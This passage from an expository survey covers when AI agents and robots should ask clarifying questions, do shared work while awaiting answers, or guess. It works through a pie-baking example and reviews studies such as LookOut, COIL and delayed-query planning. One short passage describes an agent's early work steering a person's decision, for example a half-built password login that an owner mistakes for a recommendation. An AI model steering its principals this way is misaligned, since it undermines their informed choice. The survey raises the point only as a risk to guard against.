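Training works better if it teaches the agent to recognize what it doesn't know. Patel and colleagues also trained a version of their breakfast agent to copy the teacher's actions without seeing the proposed questions. It asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, compared with 28.6% for an untrained agent that never asked. The teacher acted confidently because it could see the preferences, and the student seems to have learned to act the same way without knowing them.

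Two papers train agents more directly to decide when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. It judged correctly whether it needed to ask in about 84% of cases, counting both vague and complete instructions. Both figures were the highest among the methods compared, some of which asked about as often but judged less well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train the agent to ask about those kinds.

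The coding assistant trained on empowerment avoids both guessing and asking by stopping where the programmer has a decision to make. An agent that works alone for an hour can't rely on stopping, because nobody is there to take over. It can at least state its assumption where the person will see it, as some of the research agents do. If the login agent reports that it has assumed passwords, the owner can object before anybody signs up.

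### Early work that decides the answer

Work that looked neutral can make one answer easier to produce than the others. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, a user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models started to produce JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the user asked for CSV halfway through, two of the three had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. In another example, the user mentioned late that a budget report should give its figures in thousands. Agents tried to rescale what they had already written, and some introduced rounding errors that left the report with a lower score than if they had never been told.

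The login agent could do something similar with its quick schema. If the owner replies "whatever's easiest", the easiest method is now passwords, because the table already has a column for them. The emailed link might have been easier before the agent started. An agent can guard against this by comparing the methods as they stood before it began work and telling the owner how much of the current difference comes from that work.

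The agent's early work can also change the person's answer, as when the friend sees rice on the counter and settles for risotto. An app owner who finds a half-finished password form may take it for a recommendation. The simulated users in these experiments couldn't be swayed this way because the researchers had fixed the users' issues and preferences in advance.

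## Asking first, acting robustly first, or guessing and correcting

The login agent could wait for the owner's answer before starting, do the shared work while it waits, or build password login and replace it if the owner objects. The fastest option depends on a few durations, which are easier to work out for Alice's pie.

### Forty minutes until Alice gets home

Suppose the crust takes 30 minutes, and adding the filling and baking take another 45. Alice gets home after 40 minutes, and the robot can't reach her before then.

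| Strategy | What the robot does | Pie ready at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before starting | Waits 40 minutes, makes the crust, fills and bakes | 115 |
| Crust first | Makes the crust, waits 10 minutes, fills and bakes | 85 |
| Guess, and be right | Makes the crust, fills and bakes | 75 |
| Guess, and be wrong | Hears at minute 40 that the filling is wrong and starts again | 115 |

If the guess is right with probability p, the pie is ready at minute 115 − 40p on average. That is earlier than minute 85 only when p is above 3/4. A blind guess among three fillings has the pie ready at about minute 102 on average, so the robot should make the crust and wait.

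A robot that guesses wrong finishes no later than one that waits for an answer before starting. Asking first is therefore the worst strategy for time, and its only advantage is that it saves ingredients. Making the crust takes the first 30 minutes whether the robot then guesses or waits for an answer, so it can put off that choice until minute 30 and use whatever it has learned by then.

### The smaller of the work and the wait

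Let S be the shared work, W the wait for the answer, and R the work that depends on the answer. A robot that waits before starting finishes at W + S + R. A robot that does the shared work first finishes at max(S, W) + R, since it needs both the crust and the answer before it can go on. The difference is

S + W − max(S, W) = min(S, W)

Doing shared work while waiting therefore saves the length of the shared work or of the wait, whichever is shorter, which is 30 minutes here. If Alice came home after 10 minutes, it would save only 10, but the pie would be ready at minute 75, as early as with a correct guess. When there is enough shared work to fill the wait, guessing can't get the pie ready any sooner.

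The rule saves time only if the wait has already begun. If Alice takes 40 minutes to reply to a message and the robot makes the crust before messaging her, it still has to wait the full 40 minutes afterward.

When the wait is longer than the shared work, a correct guess gains W − S. A wrong one loses u, the time it takes to get back to where the robot would have been. Guessing is faster on average when

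p > u / (u + W − S)

For the pie, u is 30 minutes because the robot needs a new crust, so the threshold is 30/40. If the robot could lift the wrong filling out in five minutes and keep the crust, the threshold would fall to 5/15, or 1/3. A random guess among three fillings has the same chance of being right, so guessing and waiting would be equally good.

Wasted ingredients raise the threshold. If Alice minds losing a crust and a filling as much as 20 minutes of delay, u becomes 50 and the robot has to be more than 5/6 sure. If she minds the loss as much as an hour of delay, the threshold rises to 90%.

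If the wait is long enough, a wrong guess can waste a pie without causing any delay. For example, if Alice won't be home for two hours, the robot can bake a pie with a guessed filling and then make a second crust before she arrives. She can eat 45 minutes sooner if the guess was right, and the robot still finishes as early as the crust-first robot if it was wrong. With three equally likely fillings, guessing is worthwhile if she minds a wasted pie less than about 22 minutes of delay.

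If the robot can phone Alice at the office, it can have the right pie ready at minute 75. Asking at once is best if the interruption bothers her less than a 10-minute delay would, or in general less than a delay of W − S. A robot that is already 90% sure of the filling would finish at minute 79 on average by guessing, so the call would have to bother her less than a four-minute delay. As long as Alice picks up, the robot can put off the call until minute 30 without losing time. By then it may have found the answer in its surroundings, which Gulati and colleagues also give as a reason to wait.

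Alice may have several assistants. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can all ask the same person, who is available only now and then. Each agent has independent work to do and one missing requirement. While its question is pending, it can spend each period either on that work or on searching existing records for the answer. If it finds the answer, it can withdraw the question.

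The timing rule suggests that Alice should first answer the robot with less shared work left. Say that one robot has 5 minutes of shared work left, another has 30, and each answer takes her 10 minutes. The robot with 5 minutes left is idle for 5 minutes if she answers it first and 15 if she answers it second. The other robot keeps working in either case.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

The 3/4 threshold for the pie is the kind that *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives for office software. Horvitz's program, LookOut, reads an email when the user opens it and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. It then does nothing, asks, or fills in an appointment, depending on which has the highest expected utility.

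Suppose the utilities are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the program can't ask the user, it should act when the probability is above 60%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above 78%. These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold for acting is lower.

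In Horvitz's setting, doing nothing is sometimes right because the user may not want the service. Alice does want a pie, and a robot that makes the crust does better than an idle one at every probability. Horvitz also assigns a fixed utility to each outcome of asking, and his calculation leaves out any useful work the program could do before the user replies. LookOut does wait for a reply, and it waits longer when its estimated probability that the user wants help is higher.

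One of Horvitz's design principles comes closer to shared work. He recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain, because this moves the user forward and leaves less to undo. If LookOut can't work out a meeting's day and time from the message, it opens the calendar at the right week, which is useful whichever day the user picks.

He also measured how long people wanted to spend on a message before the calendar appeared. They wanted more time for longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut bases the delay before its offer on the message's length. The paper doesn't report whether users got more done with LookOut than without it.

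### Working while a question is pending

The closest experiment to the pie is by Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*. Their agent chooses a question and a plan for the time before the reply together, by maximising

(the penalty for asking) + (the expected reward until the reply) + (the expected value of where the agent is when the reply arrives)

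where the penalty is zero or negative. The plan and the question have to match, since an answer is worth little if the agent has already made the choice it was about.

In the test, the agent builds a machine with three components and chooses one of three types for each. It selects a component in one step and permanently sets that component's type in the next. The agent loses 0.2 points for every step before the machine is finished, and the discount factor is 0.9. It may ask one question, at the start, and the answer arrives two steps later.

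Over 180 simulated trials, the agent that chose its question together with the work it would do while waiting for the answer did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile fixed the ones it was surer about. An agent that asked but kept to its original building order came second, because it sometimes had to pick a less useful question when the answer to the best one would have come too late. An agent that never asked did worse than both, and one that asked and then just waited for the answer did worst.

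The last result surprised Cohn and colleagues, but it is plausible given the numbers. Waiting two steps reduces the present value of a finished machine by 19% and adds 0.4 points in penalties. Configuring the other two components takes four steps, so an agent that works on them first doesn't have to wait for its answer.

Most of this interim work involves guessing, so it isn't shared work in the strict sense. The agent guesses a component's type when a mistake is unlikely or unimportant. The best strategy in this test therefore guessed some choices and postponed another. A comparison of three pure strategies for one pie can't show this combination. The test was small, and the simulated user always answered correctly.

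*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011), an earlier paper by the same group, compares two ways of choosing a question, rather than comparing asking with acting. One picks the question whose answer should most improve the agent's plan from its current state. The other, active sampling, asks about the situation in which the agent is least sure what the person would do.

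On a grid with rewarding and unpleasant regions, the expected-improvement method always picked the better first question. When near-term rewards counted for nearly everything, active sampling did about as well as asking at random, because it ignored whether the agent would soon reach the places it asked about. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, active sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions.

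In a driving simulation, evaluating a question by expected improvement took about 200 times as long as evaluating it by active sampling. Active sampling therefore did better when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question. A hybrid that used active sampling to shortlist questions and expected improvement to choose among them matched or beat both.

The measure of improvement comes from *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010). An agent can also use this measure to decide whether to ask, by comparing the expected gain with the penalty for asking. If the reply is slow, the agent would have to measure the gain from the state it will be in when the answer arrives.

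### A lesson, a question or a handover

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, by Vats, Zhao and colleagues, describes COIL, a planner for a robot sorting a known sequence of objects. For each object, COIL chooses whether the robot should use a skill it has, learn a new one from a person, ask where the object should go, or leave the object to that person.

The simulations assign a penalty of 10 points to a job done by the robot, 80 to a job done by the person, 20 to a question about preferences, and 50, 100 or 200 to a lesson. If a lesson adds 100 points and nothing goes wrong, learning to handle an object that appears once totals 130 points, compared with 80 for handing it over. If the object appears twice, learning totals 140 and handing it over totals 160. If a lesson adds 200 points, learning gives the lower total only if the object appears at least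 four times.

COIL makes this calculation for the whole sequence at once and accounts for skills that transfer to similar objects. The problem has the same form as choosing which warehouses to open to supply every customer cheaply, and fast approximate methods exist for solving it. COIL asks about a preference only if the question is expected to lower the plan's total cost by more than 20 points.

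The strongest method competing with COIL on the grid asks whenever its confidence is low, even about objects that it then hands over. On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects, that method asked about preferences 14 times on average, while COIL asked 1.5 times. When the robot couldn't learn to pick up a shiny mug, COIL handed over the remaining mugs after one lesson, while the other method kept asking for more lessons. The total penalty in that run was 1,280 points with COIL and 2,320 with the other method.

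Vats and colleagues claim that COIL's cost was 12% to 20% lower than the best competing method's in simulated manipulation and 23% lower on the conveyor. Their tables suggest that these percentages are how much higher the competing method's cost was than COIL's. Relative to the competing method's cost, the reductions are about 11% to 17% and 19%. In a simpler grid world, the reduction was 6% when lessons had a medium cost and 3% when they had a high cost, and the 3% wasn't statistically significant. There was no reduction when lessons had a low cost, because learning to handle an object that appears once costs 80 points, the same as handing it over.

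Vats and colleagues chose these numbers and didn't measure anyone's effort. COIL also treats each object as a single job and models no delay before a reply, so it leaves out work the robot could do while waiting, such as making the crust. The team plans to extend COIL to jobs with several steps.

### Who should start

Such calculations leave out how people feel about a robot that starts on its own. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a robot. In one condition, the robot helped only when the person asked. In another, it stepped in when the person seemed stuck or slow. In a third, "proactive" condition, it helped whenever it could without getting in the way.

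Thirteen people ranked the proactive robot first, four preferred to ask for help, and one preferred the robot that waited for signs of trouble. The proactive robot did about half of the moves. People who had to ask gave the robot a similar share but finished later. People didn't finish clearly sooner with the proactive robot than with the one that waited for trouble, probably because people move objects much faster than the robot does.

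The robot knew where every object belonged, so the study supports starting without a request when the goal is clear. It didn't test a robot that might put a cup in the wrong place. People in the joystick experiments knew that the robot might have misunderstood them, and they tended to prefer slower help that left them in control. Participants in the tray study also had to record each step on a tablet, which gave the robot more chances to step in than it would have at home.

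Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Assistance Without Interruption*, forbid the robot to ask or interrupt. It must choose a useful action and when to take it, such as fetching a bin while someone peels an apple. Their method saved the simulated person an average of 29 steps per task, compared with 20 for the best language-model method they tested. But the robot had the person's complete plan in advance, which an assistant with several candidate rewards doesn't have.

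### Nine cases in one table

The timing rule depends on how the answer arrives, how much shared work there is, and how long a mistake takes to undo. These vary a good deal across the nine cases.

| Case | What is unknown | How the answer arrives | Shared work | What the assistant defers | How it undoes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie robot | The filling | Alice comes home and the robot asks | The crust | The filling | Makes a new pie |
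| NOAH and MOLGEN | The order of steps, or which objects to use | The program works out constraints | Steps and objects common to every remaining plan | Orders and objects that nothing has settled yet | Backtracks, within limits, before anyone acts |
| Minimax regret with questions | Exact reward values | The person answers before work starts | None until the questions end | The choice of policy | Can't, but limits the largest loss |
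| Reward announced later | The whole reward function | At a random time, whatever the agent does | Moving to where it can pursue any candidate | Entering a room it can't leave | Often can't |
| Simulated kitchen and Minecraft | The recipe or the house plan | The person's own work gives clues | Fetching common ingredients, clearing a foundation | Pouring, final decorations | Breaks a wrong block, but can't undo a pour |
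| Robot arm | The object | The person pushes the joystick | Movement toward every object | Turning toward one object | Moves back |
| Widening options | The goal | The assistant doesn't use one | Opening doors, writing predictable code | Whatever the person has to decide | The person ignores or deletes the help |
| Household robot | Which changes the owner minds | The owner answers questions | Going to the door | Opening it, crossing the carpet | May be unable to |
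| Language model agent | Which reading of the request is right | The user replies, or the files contain the answer | Reading code, writing common tests | The sign-in method | Reverts edits, but can't unsend emails |

The last column explains much of the difference in how boldly these assistants should act. Within a single job, a language model agent may need to act as boldly as the Minecraft assistant on some steps and as cautiously as the kitchen assistant on others. It therefore needs a separate threshold for each step, and a high overall success rate doesn't justify letting it guess about an email to a customer.

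The assistant can treat the wait as fixed when the answer will arrive at the same time regardless of what it does, as with Alice's return and the announcement in the delayed specification game. The household robot's wait begins only when it asks, so it should ask before it walks to the door. When the person is working too, the assistant's help can shorten or lengthen the wait. Fetching the onions brings a cook sooner to a step that reveals what they want, but an arm that moves well on its own gives the person less reason to push the joystick, so the program gets less evidence about their goal.

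The amount of shared work also varies. The household robot has only a short walk to do before it needs permission, so walking early saves at most the time the walk takes. The method that asks all its questions before acting would finish the pie at minute 115, because it waits for the answer before making the crust.

The timing rule doesn't apply to NOAH and MOLGEN because they compute their answers instead of waiting for them. It also doesn't apply to an assistant that only widens the person's options, because that assistant doesn't need an answer.
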